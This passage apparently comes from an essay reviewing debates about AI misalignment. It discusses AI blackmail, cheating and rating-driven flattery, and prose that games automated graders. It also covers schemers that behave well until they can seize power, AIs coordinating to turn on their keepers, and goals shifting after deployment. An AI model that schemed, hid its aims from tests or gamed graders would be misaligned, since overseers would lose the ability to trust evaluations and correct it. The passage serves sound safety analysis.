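Barnett and colleagues reply that these cases are all recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They are right that the cases don't look like random goals. But almost any misconduct could be called human, so a theory of human drives would have been hard to refute with a list like this. Scoring explains some of the cases more precisely. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, we should expect flattery whether or not the model resembles a person.

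The book's website has better examples of inhuman behaviour. Long conversations between language models can turn into strange gibberish, and GPT-5 has written bad prose that other language models rated as delightful. Neither would be surprising as a by-product of training. Conversations between two chatbots are rare in human text, and a model that learned to get high scores from automatic graders might well write prose that only those graders rate highly. But by-products can be very strange, so a behaviour that can be traced to scoring may still be harmful or hard to predict.

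Resemblance to people isn't much reassurance either. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought the question of alien preferences was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to them. People who would accept neither can still agree with the essay's whole account of where misbehaviour comes from.

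Yudkowsky and Soares have another reply to evidence that good behaviours go together in language models. If a little bad training makes a model bad in general, perhaps a little good training makes it good in general. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* warns that the model's concept of goodness may match real goodness only roughly, for example by giving too much weight to social consensus. It adds that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving its behaviour. The first problem is the same as in CoinRun, with goodness in place of the coin. The experiments so far can't rule out that problem, because they test models in situations where people can still tell whether an answer is good.

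### Evidence from weaker systems

Almost all of this evidence comes from systems that could not have taken power even if they had tried. Suppose a capable schemer would behave badly only when it had a real chance of success. Until then, it would pass every test as often as an honest system would, so good behaviour would not change the odds that a system is a schemer rather than honest, however long it lasted. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the related point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later, depending on what motivated it.

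Good behaviour does provide evidence against clumsier schemers. A system that wanted power but misjudged its chances would sometimes try too early, and Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. If so, we should see failed attempts before successful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons that wait until they are fully grown and then turn on their keepers together. The comparison depends on the young dragons being patient and able to coordinate, and we would need evidence that AIs would be too. Carlsmith thinks that such coordination deserves attention but that Yudkowsky assumes it too readily for systems only slightly more capable than people.

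The process may also change as systems improve, which would make current evidence less relevant. Anthropic gives this as one of its two main doubts about the persona model. Models learn to imitate characters by predicting text, so longer and heavier training afterwards may make them less like any character. The other doubt is whether, even now, the Assistant accounts for all of a system's behaviour or later training also creates goals that belong to no character. If reward comes to shape systems more than text does, the paperclip and bird-name results will be less useful for predicting what the next systems will be like, and evidence about cheating will be more useful.

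Goals could also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that systems which begin with selfish but modest aims may develop more coordinated, long-term ones while in use, for instance when many copies share information. A test before release would miss this because the motivation wouldn't exist yet. The behavioural selection model also leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own aims, which its author considers one of the most important omissions. People sometimes change their goals after long reflection, and no experiment on current systems has shown what goals a much more capable system would have after doing the same.
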